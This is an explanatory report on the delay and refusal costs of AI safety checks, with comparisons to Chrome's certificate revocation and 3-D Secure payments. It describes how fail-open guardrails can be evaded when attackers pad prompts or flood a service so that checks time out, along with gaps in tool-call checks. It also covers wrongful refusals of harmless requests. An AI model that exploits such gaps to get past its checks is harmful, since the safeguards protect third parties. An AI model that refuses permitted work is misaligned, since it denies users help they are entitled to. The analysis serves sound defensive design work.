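| On 50-token chunks, before display | 2.3 s | 11.3 s | 0 |
| On every token, at 2.3 ms each | 1.0 s | 12.2 s | As many as the guard needs to recognise the harm |
| On 50-token passages, after display | 1.0 s | 11.0 s | 65 |
| On the whole answer, after display | 1.0 s | 11.0 s | 400, until the company withdraws them |
| On the whole answer, before display, for suspected users only | 11.3 s for them, 1.0 s for others | 11.3 s for them, 11.0 s for others | 0 for them, 400 for others |

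### Which harms allow a late check

A check for insults can run after the text appears on the screen. The user may read an insult before the check catches it, but the company can remove it and apologise, and a few seconds' exposure does little damage.

Dangerous instructions are different because the person reading them may want to keep them. That person can copy the text or record the screen before it disappears. Someone who connects to the model through their own software can ignore the request to delete the text. Withdrawing text therefore protects readers who didn't want to see it, but doesn't stop someone who was looking for dangerous instructions from keeping them.

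How much a late block prevents also depends on how much text it takes to do harm. The first 65 tokens of a long laboratory procedure may be useless, whereas the first 250 could include the crucial step. A password or phone number takes up only a few tokens.

A check on a payment or a file deletion has to finish before the action runs, because a later check can't prevent it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put the check next to the tool that performs the action, and to pause for approval before steps such as cancelling an order or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). When several agents work in a chain, OpenAI's prompt checks run only on the first agent and its output checks only on the last, so they can miss an action in between.

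Even checks on tools have gaps. Those in OpenAI's toolkit cover functions that developers define, but not its built-in tools for running shell commands and editing files, so a developer who wants to prevent deletions has to guard those tools another way. Microsoft has a preview feature that checks an agent's tool calls and their results, but only if the customer includes those checks in the agent's settings. An agent's settings completely replace those of the model it runs on, even where the model's are stricter.

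### When a check runs out of time

In Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails*, customers can choose "flag", "ignore" or "block" for each category of harm, separately for prompts and answers. The choice also determines what happens when the guard model doesn't respond. Cloudflare blocks the request if any category is set to "block", but lets it go ahead without that check if a category is only set to "flag". Customers who choose "flag" to avoid false refusals may not realise that they have also chosen to fail open.

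Azure OpenAI also fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The reply still carries the usual success code, so developers have to check the filter results for an error message to know that filtering didn't happen.

OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introduction to its library of checks, describes a default "fail-safe" mode, which treats a check that couldn't run as one that found nothing wrong. One cause it mentions is an invalid model name, so a typing error could disable a check on every request while the product appeared to work normally. Developers have to switch on a stricter mode to get an error instead.

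Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide on the website of the software company Splunk, recommends letting content through and alerting engineers when a check takes longer than 200 milliseconds. The 0.3-second classifier on the timeline would exceed that limit on every request, so it would never block anything. The guide also recommends blocking content when a safety-critical check times out, and gives the removal of personal data as an example. If that check took 250 milliseconds, the two rules would conflict, and a developer who had implemented only the first would let the data through.

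A faster check can pass its tests and still stop working when traffic rises. Take one that needs an average of 0.02 seconds of server time, with a limit of 0.2 seconds. The queue formula given earlier yields the average time, *T*, for each level of load. If the time each check needs varies at random in the standard way (an exponential distribution), the share of checks that miss the limit is:

Share = *e*^(−0.2/*T*)

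| Server busy | Average time | Checks that miss the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 s | 0.7% |
| 80% | 0.10 s | 14% |
| 90% | 0.20 s | 37% |
| 95% | 0.40 s | 61% |

A server that is busy half the time becomes busy 90 percent of the time if traffic rises by 80 percent. With a rule to fail open, more than a third of requests would go through unchecked, although nobody had changed a setting or decided to accept the risk. This assumes that the server still completes late checks, since dropping them would shorten the queue. The percentages would differ in real systems, but the danger is greatest when demand exceeds what the servers can handle.

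Long texts usually take longer to check, so the check is more likely to miss its time limit and let them through unchecked. An attacker could exploit this by padding a harmful prompt with harmless text. An attacker could also flood the service with requests to slow down the check for everyone.

Failing closed under the same load would block 37 percent of requests. Users would complain within minutes, and engineers would have to add servers or speed up the check. When a system fails open, users notice nothing, so the company has to count the unchecked requests itself and treat a rise as a fault.

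When a check on an agent's action times out, a company can often delay the action instead of blocking it or letting it run unchecked. OpenAI recommends blocking a sensitive cybersecurity action if its review times out, but its toolkit can also save a paused task and resume it later. A payment can then wait in a queue until a reviewer or a less busy server checks it.

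## Calculating what the delay costs

Suppose a chatbot takes 6 seconds to complete a typical reply, and a new safety check would increase that to 6.5 seconds. The median in the WildChat records of everyday ChatGPT use was also 6 seconds, so the estimates by Chen and colleagues are a reasonable starting point for calculating what the company would lose.

### From half a second to lost messages

Chen and colleagues measured delay as the logarithm of one plus the number of seconds, so an extra half second counts for less when the wait is already long. Going from 6 seconds to 6.5 raises this measure by:

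ln(7.5 / 7) = 0.069

Each one-unit increase in the measure lowered the continuation rate by 1.8 percentage points. The check would therefore lower it by 0.069 × 1.8, or about 0.12 points, from a base of 39.2 percent. That is about 1,240 fewer follow-up messages per million replies. The highest estimate, from replies sent to the same internet address, was 6.7 points per unit, which would mean a loss of 0.46 points.

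When a user stops replying, the messages they would have sent later are lost too. WildChat users continued after 17.6 percent of first replies and 73.5 percent of later ones, for an average of 1 + 0.176 / (1 − 0.735), or 1.66 replies per conversation. Lowering both rates by 0.12 percentage points reduces the total number of replies by about 0.5 percent.

Adding the same half second would subtract 0.40 points for a 1-second reply and 0.04 points for a 20-second one, if the logarithmic relationship still holds for delays too short for WildChat to record.

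The margin of error on the main estimate runs from a loss of 0.03 points to 0.22. For GPT-4-class models, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.09 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.28. The loss for a current assistant could therefore be zero or almost as large as the main estimate.

A company doesn't always lose money when users send fewer messages. Subscribers pay the same price however many they send, and the company saves the cost of answering. The serious loss would be cancelled subscriptions, which neither set of records covers.

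### Why the video slope gives the wrong answer

At Krishnan and Sitaraman's slope of 5.8 points per second, the loss from half a second would be 2.9 points, about 23 times the WildChat estimate. But the slope measures viewers abandoning a video before seeing any of it, whereas a chatbot user who doesn't send another message has already received an answer. The slope also covers only the wait before the video starts, while the WildChat times run until the reply is complete. The products differ too, since many of the viewers were sampling one short clip after another.

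Google's search experiment is a better check on the size of the effect. A 400-millisecond delay reduced searches by 0.59 percent over six weeks, close to the 0.5 percent fall in chatbot replies calculated above. Search is also a different product from a chatbot, but both figures measure how much people kept using a service that still worked.

### What a wrongful refusal costs

A check can also drive users away by refusing harmless requests. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured the effect of refusals from existing records. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer one user's prompt and refuse a nearly identical prompt from someone else. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in the two cases. Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points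 in seven of them and had no detectable effect in the other six. For GPT-4o on general WildChat traffic, the drop was 7.6 points.

An automated moderation system had rated every prompt as at least slightly concerning, so some of the refusals were justified. Nobody has made the same measurement for requests known to be harmless.

On these figures, one refusal lowers continuation by 7.6 points, about as much as 60 half-second delays, but refusals are much rarer. Anthropic reports cutting them from 0.38 to 0.05 per 100 harmless requests, which would raise continuation by an average of 0.025 points. Slowing every reply by half a second would lower it by about five times as much, so if cutting refusals required that delay, continuation would fall overall.

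A cascade would reduce the average loss from delay to 0.007 points, well below the 0.025 saved by avoiding refusals, if only the 5.5 percent of traffic that Anthropic's first-stage probe passes on had to wait the extra half second. However, in Anthropic's like-for-like comparison, refusals fell only from 0.073 to 0.050 per 100. That saves less than 0.002 points, so even with a cascade, the loss from delay would be larger than the saving.

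Continuation probably understates how much refusals bother people. A half-second delay only postpones the answer, while a refusal withholds it. Many people also continue after a refusal only to try again. Among GPT-3.5 users in one of Kireyev's groups, 78 percent of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. So cutting refusals by 0.33 per 100 may matter more to users than an extra half-second of waiting, even though the continuation figures suggest the opposite.

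Some users also get far more refusals than others. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's first classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student could get several in a week while most users got none. An earlier prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic. At 7.6 points per refusal, that would have lowered continuation by 3.3 points overall. Cunningham and colleagues say that refusals and computing costs, not delay, limited the use of the first system.

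*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people each judged 18 responses. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. The AI refused because it lacked information, not for safety reasons.

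In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how 480 people reacted to safety refusals while playing users with harmless or malicious motives. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The participants' motives made almost no difference, and they liked full answers best even when playing someone with bad intentions. A company that tuned its safety check to users' ratings would therefore end up helping malicious users.

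### Who can detect the loss

To see whether a check reduces continuation, a company needs a randomised test with enough replies. The rule of thumb given earlier for comparing averages also works for a yes-or-no outcome:

Replies needed in each group = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the continuation rate, 0.392, and *d* is the difference to detect. Halving *d* quadruples the required sample size because *d* is squared, as Spotify's *Sample size* points out.

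| Source of the estimate | Loss from half a second | Replies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, low end of the margin | 0.03 points | 50 million |
| WildChat, main estimate | 0.12 points | 2.5 million |
| WildChat, same internet address | 0.46 points | 180,000 |
| Video slope | 2.9 points | 4,500 |

A service that sends 10 million replies a day could collect the 5 million needed for the main estimate in half a day, but it should run the test for weeks in case the effect grows over time, as it did at Google. A service that sends 10,000 a day would need well over a year to collect that many. If a small company tests 4,500 replies per group and finds no effect, it can rule out an effect as large as the video slope, but not the smaller one that the WildChat data suggest.

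The formula also assumes that replies are independent, but replies to the same person are not. In the GPT-3.5 group with many persistent users, Kireyev's margin of error became 6.55 times as wide after allowing for repeat users. A test would need about 43 times as many replies to bring the margin back down. Most services would need a smaller correction, but a company that ignores repeat users may mistake the habits of a few heavy users for an effect of the check.

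### Harm is harder to measure than delay

Suppose that, without the check, 1 reply in 100 million leads to a serious incident. A group of 2.5 million unchecked replies would then produce 0.025 incidents on average, and the company would have a 97.5 percent chance of seeing none. It would need 300 million unchecked replies for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A test large enough to measure the delay would therefore have to be more than a hundred times larger to measure the check's benefit.

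The imbalance gets worse over time because users react to a delay within days, while a fraud that began with a chatbot's answer may come to light months later. The victim may never have used the chatbot, in which case the company's usage figures don't change. Kireyev notes that experiments on refusals are also difficult because they require deliberately answering risky prompts for some users. Companies that rent a model can't run these experiments because they don't control when the model refuses.

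OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in 2025, though not over delay, when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, tests on a small number of users had looked good, while some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests tracked this sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and later described the launch as "the wrong call", as quoted in ISPR's *Perils of presence*.

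### The break-even point

The natural reply is that harm costs companies money as well. An incident can bring lawsuits and repair work, and a bank or hospital may refuse to buy an assistant that lacks the check. A company can estimate these costs in advance and compare them with the cost of delay. The check pays for itself if:

*r* × *e* × *s* × *H* + *b* > *d* × *v* + *f* × *w* + *k*

The left side is the expected benefit per reply and the right side is the expected cost. Most of the values below are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

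| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Chance that an unchecked reply causes a serious incident | 1 in 100 million (assumed) |
| *e* | Share of incidents that the check prevents | 50% (assumed) |
| *H* | Total harm from one incident, in dollars | Varies below |
| *s* | Share of that harm that the company pays for | Varies below |
| *b* | Profit per reply from customers who insist on the check | 0 (assumed) |
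| *d* | Fall in continuation | 0.12 points (WildChat) |
| *v* | Profit from a follow-up message and those after it | 1 cent (assumed) |
| *f* | Share of requests wrongly refused | 0.05% (Anthropic) |
| *w* | Cost to the company of a wrongful refusal | 2 cents (assumed) |
| *k* | Extra computing cost per reply | 1% (Anthropic) of half a cent (assumed) |

For a billion replies, the delay costs $12,400, the refusals $10,000 and the computing $50,000. The delay is about a sixth of the $72,400 total. The check prevents five incidents, so it breaks even if each would have cost the company $14,480. If the check added 23.7 percent to compute, as Anthropic's first classifiers did, computing alone would cost almost $1.2 million.

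Uncertainty about the incident rate affects the break-even cost more than the choice of delay estimate does. The highest WildChat estimate raises the break-even cost to about $21,000 per incident, and even the video slope raises it only to $70,000. If incidents are a hundred times rarer than assumed, it rises to $1.4 million. Estimating the incident rate therefore deserves more effort than refining the delay estimate.

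The formula also shows when a company would cut a check that society would want to keep. Suppose each incident does $100,000 of harm and the company pays for a tenth of it. The check prevents $500,000 of harm per billion replies at a cost of $72,400, but it saves the company only $50,000. The company would therefore profit from cutting the check even if it measured everything correctly. Liability rules would change the result by raising *s*. A customer that insisted on the check would also change it, if that customer's business were worth more than $22,400 in profit per billion replies.

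When *H* is very large, a company can justify many false refusals. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, even though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. A less capable model answered the blocked queries instead, which lowers *w*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic put such switches, including those for chemistry and cybersecurity, at under 5 percent of sessions.

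### Setting a latency budget

A latency budget is the longest delay that a company will accept from a check. The company can set one in five steps.

1. Record how long users wait now for the first and last words, in typical and slow cases, at the busiest hour. Voice agents and coding agents need separate budgets.
2. Estimate the harm before measuring the delay, so that a precise figure for lost messages doesn't crowd out a rough one for incidents. Include harm to people outside the company, and give a range.
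3. Add delays of several lengths, without any check, to the replies of randomly chosen users for several weeks. Count the people who leave before the first word as well as those who stop after an answer. A company too small for this can borrow a range of estimates from a similar product.
4. Solve the break-even formula for the delay.
5. Compare the budget with the delay that the check adds in slow cases, and decide what happens when it runs over. Repeat the exercise when the model or the users change.

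For step 4, suppose that an incident costs the company $20,000 and the other values stay as they were. Preventing five incidents saves $100,000 per billion replies. After $60,000 for refusals and computing, $40,000 remains to cover the delay, which pays for 4 million lost messages, or 0.4 points of continuation. On a 6-second reply, the longest acceptable delay is then:

7 × (*e*^(0.4/1.8) − 1) = 1.7 seconds

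(Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the share of incidents prevented.) Using the highest WildChat estimate replaces 1.8 with 6.7 and shrinks the budget to 0.43 seconds. The half-second check fits the first budget but slightly exceeds the second. A company facing the smaller budget could try to make the check a tenth of a second faster before considering whether to remove it.

### Common mistakes

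One way to overestimate the harm a check does is to blame it for all the time lost by not streaming. Another is to compare users who met refusals with everyone else, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. For one model, Koala-13b, this simple comparison gave a loss of 21 points, which fell to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for the prompts.

Other mistakes lead a company to underestimate a check's drawbacks. It may time the check on an idle machine, or read "no significant effect" in a small test as "no effect". It may also count every message after a refusal as a sign of a satisfied user. In Kireyev's GPT-3.5 group, 41 percent of those messages were empty, sent only to make the model try again.

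## How browsers and card payments treated slow security checks

Browser makers and online shops dealt with slow security checks long before AI companies did. In 2012, Google announced that Chrome would drop a check that typically took about 0.3 seconds. European shops still use a check on card payments that could once add 15 seconds or more, so the length of the delay alone doesn't determine which checks survive.

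### Why Chrome stopped checking certificates

When someone opens their bank's website, the bank's server sends a certificate, which is a signed file, issued by a certificate authority, that proves the site is genuine. Anyone who steals the site's secret key can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires, which in 2014 could take up to five years. The bank can ask the authority to revoke the certificate, but this protects only people whose browsers receive notice of the revocation.

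In 2012, the major desktop browsers contacted the certificate authority while a page was loading to check whether the site's certificate had been revoked, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, argued against this in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. A successful check took a median of about 300 milliseconds and an average of nearly a second. It also showed the authority which site the user was visiting.

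Langley mainly argued that the checks didn't stop attackers, because browsers accepted the certificate anyway when the certificate authority didn't answer. He compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Suppose a thief with a bank's stolen key runs a fake Wi-Fi network in a café. To use the key, the thief has to intercept a customer's traffic, and can therefore block the OCSP query too.

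Failing closed would also have locked some hotel guests out of Wi-Fi, because login pages often need a certificate but block access to OCSP servers. Langley added in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that attackers could have taken down many websites at once by overloading one OCSP service. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2020) reports that even without an attack, 9.9 percent of Firefox's OCSP queries timed out after one second. If Firefox had failed closed, each of those timeouts would have blocked a page, nearly always a legitimate one.

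GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, on a security website critical of Chrome, objects that not every attacker can block the query. Someone who hijacks a site's address, for example, may receive its traffic without controlling its visitors' connections. Langley answered that this attacker could attach an OCSP response from before the revocation, which stays valid for days, or obtain a new certificate by posing as the site's owner. He accepted that failing open is still useful when a computer checks a signed program, because an attacker who has only emailed the program usually can't interfere with the recipient's connection.

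### What Chrome users lost

Chrome replaced most of the checks with CRLSets, short lists of revoked certificates that Google sends to browsers through Chrome's update system. Pages load without waiting for a check because the browser already has the list. The lists are also harder to block, since an attacker has to stop every update after the certificate is revoked, not just one query during the attack.

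The weakness of CRLSets was that they covered few revocations. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that they contained 0.35 percent of about 11.5 million revocations. Even for the 1,000 most popular sites, they included 41 of 392 revocations. Google limited the list to 250 kilobytes. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley acknowledged that the list would never cover much, and estimated that a fuller one would take 39 megabytes, growing to about 300 megabytes within five years.

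These percentages exaggerate the loss, because site owners revoke many certificates for administrative reasons. Google had hoped that certificate authorities would identify the important revocations, but most didn't. Chrome also kept online checks for a more expensive class of certificate that requires closer vetting of the owner.

Still, the gap mattered in 2014, when a bug called Heartbleed put many sites' secret keys at risk. Cloudflare showed that Chrome loaded a site with a revoked certificate without a warning, while Firefox blocked it. The PKI Consortium (2014), writing on behalf of certificate authorities, complained that Google had not adequately told users about the change.

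Chrome's rivals mostly kept the check on desktop computers, although they should soon have dropped it if competition had forced them to match Chrome's speed. Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system three years after Langley's announcement. On desktops, Firefox, Internet Explorer and most versions of Safari still checked ordinary certificates. On phones, none of the browsers checked any certificates. Liu and colleagues believe the developers wanted to save bandwidth, and note that checks take more time and battery power on a phone. The phone results fit the impatience argument better, although they don't show that any developer was responding to a rival.

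The delay later shrank, but Chrome did not restore the check. *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation*, by Zhu, Amann and Heidemann, reports a median OCSP lookup of about 20 milliseconds on a university network in 2015, compared with 291 in a 2012 study. Certificate authorities had moved most OCSP traffic to content delivery networks, whose servers are close to users. If speed had been Google's only objection, this improvement should have weakened it considerably. However, the university had a fast connection, and Mozilla later measured a median of 100 milliseconds among Firefox users.

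A faster design called stapling already existed. The website fetches a signed OCSP response in advance and sends it with its certificate, so the browser doesn't need to contact anyone else. But only 3 percent of the certificates that Liu and colleagues examined came from servers that supported stapling. A thief could also leave out the response unless browsers required one. Stapling required website operators everywhere to change their servers, whereas Google could introduce CRLSets on its own.

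### Firefox's replacement and the end of OCSP

Firefox had no list of revoked certificates that was both fast and complete until 2025. That year it introduced CRLite, which compresses all known revocations into a 4-megabyte file that the browser downloads every 45 days, with small updates in between. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the downloads average 300 kilobytes a day. Mozilla had shown in 2020 that an earlier version was faster than OCSP 99 percent of the time, but that version used too much bandwidth for general release. As the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80 percent, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

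Chrome therefore removed its check in 2012 and added a small replacement, while Firefox redesigned its own thirteen years later. In 2025, Chrome's lists still covered only about 1 percent of revocations. Shorter certificate lifetimes will reduce the danger. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together*, the maximum will fall from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, so a thief will have weeks, rather than more than a year, to use a stolen key.

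The rest of the industry abandoned OCSP mainly for reasons other than speed. The justification in the CA/Browser Forum's *SC-63* cites privacy, frequent faults and the cost of running the service. Certificate authorities voted 28 to 1 to make OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory, and Google, Mozilla and Apple also voted in favour (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC063v4*, 2023).

Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown and simpler operations as another. *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (Ristić, 2025) suggests that the approaching shutdown may have pushed Mozilla to finish CRLite.

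### The extra step at the checkout

3-D Secure (3DS) lets the bank that issued a card confirm the buyer's identity during an online purchase. The bank can approve the purchase using data about the buyer and the order, without the buyer noticing. It can also ask the buyer to enter a code from a text message or use a fingerprint in the bank's app.

Estimates of lost sales vary too widely for a shop to rely on any single figure, and most come from companies that sell payment or fraud-prevention services. *The upside of 3DS 2 implemented well* (Guzu, 2020) cites tests in which the first version of 3DS added 15 seconds or more, and a Visa estimate that stronger authentication could increase abandoned purchases by 30 percent. Forter's *The real cost of 3DS* (2020) puts the overall effect on European sales at roughly 25 percent. In Britain, Amazon reported that 3.7 percent of buyers abandoned the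 check, while Microsoft reported 15 percent. Digital Transactions reports that an older version of 3DS reduced completed purchases by an average of 43 percent in the United States but increased them by almost 30 percent in India.

Security checks can also reduce sales by leading banks to decline more payments. *The truth about 3DS and conversion*, a talk by Batra and Blujdea of the payment company Stripe, describes a 2024 experiment on American purchases. When Stripe requested 3DS, the share of purchases completed fell from 87 to 82 percent. Many American banks treated the request as a sign of fraud and declined more payments. The talk doesn't explain how Stripe chose the purchases, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but buyers' impatience can't be the main cause because most buyers saw no extra step.

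### Where shops could choose and where they couldn't

American shops can decide whether to use 3DS, and most avoid it. A payments executive quoted in PYMNTS's *3DS 2.0 Demands More Attention as Fraud Defense From Issuers and Merchants* attributes this to fear of losing sales. A shop that skips 3DS takes on the risk of fraud, but that risk is often not enough to make it use the check.

In 2026 Visa began offering American shops a discount of 0.05 percent of the sale price for sending banks extra data through 3DS. One way to qualify is to send the data without letting the bank challenge the buyer. Stripe found that sending data this way for every American purchase reduced the share of purchases completed by 0.17 percentage points.

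If a shop gets 10,000 attempted purchases of $100 each, and 8,500 would normally succeed, the discount saves it about $425. The 17 lost sales cost $340 if the shop makes $20 on each, but $510 if it makes $30. So some shops would lose money by accepting the discount, even without a visible delay. This calculation leaves out any saving from reduced fraud.

In the European Union, the revised Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication (SCA) for electronic payments, with some exemptions. Buyers must prove their identity in two ways, for example with their own phone and a fingerprint. As Guzu recounts, lobbying by merchants and payment companies delayed enforcement once across Europe and twice in Britain, but did not remove the requirement.

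Once nearly every bank had to authenticate buyers, they had more reason to make authentication easy. Batra and Blujdea report that 80 percent of challenges in France use fingerprints or other biometrics and 6 percent use one-time codes. In the United States, more than half use codes sent by text message. A separate industry comparison in The Paypers' *3-D Secure findings highlight missed opportunities for online merchants* puts the 3DS success rate at 82 percent in Europe and 61 percent in North America.

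The mandate may not explain the whole difference. Batra and Blujdea point out in *The conversion paradox* that French cardholders were used to entering PINs long before people in many other countries. They also say new mandates often reduce sales at first. Japan avoided a drop after its mandate began in April 2025. The number of payments using 3DS quadrupled, about 93 percent of purchases succeeded, and disputes were more than 30 percent lower than a year earlier. Stripe sells tools for managing 3DS, so it has a commercial reason to present these results favourably.

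### Fraud and exemptions in Europe

European regulators publish much better evidence on whether the check works. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers payments from 2022 to 2024. In 2024, buyers went through strong customer authentication (SCA) for 64 percent of electronic card payments by value but only 40 percent by number, largely because tapping a card in a shop is usually exempt. Within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the fraud rate for card payments without SCA was twice the rate for payments with it.

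The comparison doesn't prove that SCA halves fraud, because the two groups contain different kinds of payments. For bank transfers, the fraud rate was higher with SCA. The regulators say this is probably because banks apply SCA to larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts.

The main reasons for skipping SCA in remote card payments, most of them online, were as follows.

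| Reason | Share of remote card payments without SCA, 2024 | Fraud as a share of value, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The payment provider judged the risk to be low | 29% | 0.08–0.09% |
| The provider reported the payment as outside the rules | 26% | 0.16–0.18% |
| The shop took a payment the buyer had authorised earlier | 22% | 0.12–0.15% |

These rates are well above the 0.033 percent average for all card payments, but that average includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rarer. The regulators want to investigate the payments reported as outside the rules because some providers may be misapplying the rules.

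The low-risk exemption works like a cascade, with a quick risk assessment as the first stage. Only providers with low fraud rates can use it, and only for payments of up to €500. A provider that uses an exemption is liable for unauthorised payments, so it pays for at least some of its mistakes.

Fraudsters have adapted to SCA. According to the EBA (2025), new types of fraud often target exempt payments or trick customers into approving the payment themselves. Customers bore about 85 percent of losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, compared with 38 percent for cards. SCA confirms who is paying, so it does little to protect customers whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay.

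### Why the outcomes differed

The clearest difference is that a rule bound every competitor in European card payments, but not in browsers. A European shop couldn't easily win customers by skipping SCA, because its rivals had to follow the same law. Until March 2024, industry rules required certificate authorities to offer OCSP, but Chrome didn't have to use it. A law that required AI companies to have a safety check but didn't specify which traffic it had to cover could leave a similar gap.

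OCSP was also easier to drop because attackers could defeat it. Google could argue that the check delayed users while giving them almost no protection, whereas European regulators can point to lower card fraud. Langley's criticism could also apply to AI checks that let requests through when they time out, if attackers can cause the delay.

Whether a company keeps a security check also depends on who bears the harm, but a company that bears it may still drop the check. When a criminal impersonates a website, the victims are its visitors and its owner, not the browser's developer. American shops bear the cost of fraud when they skip 3DS, but many skip it anyway because they expect that using it would lose them more in sales than they would lose to fraud.

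Faster designs helped in both industries, but they took years. The law required European banks to run their checks, so the banks had to improve them, and Mozilla completed CRLite as Let's Encrypt was preparing to close its service. A firm deadline may therefore do more to produce a fast check than letting each company decide whether speeding it up is worthwhile.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

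CRLite works because a certificate's status is the same for everyone and the browser can download it in advance. A chatbot's safety check can't look up a newly written prompt on a list, so it has to interpret the text, which takes computation and causes false refusals. Anthropic's probe, which reuses calculations the model has already made, is closer to CRLite, but its result is still a probability.

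3DS often requires the buyer to do something, so some buyers abandon purchases because they can't find their phone or never receive a code. 3DS therefore resembles a coding agent's permission prompts more than a classifier that requires no action from the user.

Payment fraud is also much easier to count than harm from AI. Cardholders notice false charges and complain, which lets regulators calculate a fraud rate for each exemption. A similar rule for AI would let companies with low rates of harm skip slow checks, but it would be hard to enforce if victims didn't know a chatbot was involved.

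Cardholders who wait for a 3-D Secure (3DS) check are protecting their own money. Someone who waits for a classifier designed to prevent weapons development gets little direct benefit, because it mostly protects other people. Users therefore have less reason to tolerate the delay, and a company has less to gain by advertising the check.

European law is also much less effective when a payment leaves the region. In 2024, card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher when the recipient's payment provider was outside the European Economic Area than for domestic payments. Missing authentication is only part of the reason, since cross-border payments attract more fraud anyway. But a national rule on AI checks would be limited in a similar way if users could easily switch to a foreign service that didn't run the checks.

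## What AI companies have done with slow checks

In September 2025, OpenAI began passing some ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of distress to a slower, more careful model. Within weeks it was sending them to a fast model instead. This case nearly fits the argument that companies cut slow safety checks because users are impatient, although OpenAI maintains that the fast model had become just as good. In other cases, companies have made a check cheaper to run or held back a product until its checks improved.

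The best-documented cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, and the evidence comes mostly from the companies' own announcements. A company has little reason to announce that it has weakened a check, so unannounced cuts are probably missing from the record.

### A slower model for people in distress

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, which makes users wait. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), these models followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to trick. OpenAI therefore planned to use ChatGPT's router, which picks a model for each message, as a safety check. If the router detected acute distress, a reasoning model would answer, even if the user had chosen a different model.

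OpenAI started testing the system later that month. The head of ChatGPT said the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). The technology news site The Decoder reports that users objected to the secrecy and felt patronised; they did not complain about waiting. In one user's tests, the site adds, even harmless personal messages triggered the switch.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, and began routing these conversations to it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Instant now performed "just as well" as the reasoning model on such questions, and the change would "more quickly provide helpful and beneficial responses". This shortened the wait but didn't settle the complaints, because the router still overrode the user's choice of an older model.

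OpenAI later published safety results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). They give the share of answers that other language models judged did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | Instant, August 2025 | Instant, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
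| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The first two improvements look very large partly because OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. On the two self-harm tests, which were older, failures fell by a little under half.

However, both columns describe the fast model. The addendum doesn't include scores for the reasoning model that OpenAI replaced, so readers can't check the claim that Instant was just as good. Even a small difference could matter. If the reasoning model had scored 95 percent on the first test, Instant's 92.6 percent would mean about 50 percent more failures.

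OpenAI gave speed as a reason for this change, and faster replies may also have been safer, because someone in a crisis who sees nothing on the screen for 20 seconds might close the page. OpenAI published no figures on how many people did so, or on how much time the switch to Instant saved. Other checks stayed in place, including the classifiers that, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), assess text, images and audio in real time.

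### The router rollback

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to Go, its $5-a-month plan, to reasoning models. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay more, kept automatic switching.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI rolled back the router. In a release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, OpenAI wrote that it wanted "to maximise choice". WIRED's *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025) cites one unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. WIRED connects this to waiting, since reasoning models can take minutes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives cost as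 the reason in its title. That is plausible, because the router had raised the share of free users using reasoning models from less than 1 percent to 7 percent, and those models are more expensive to run.
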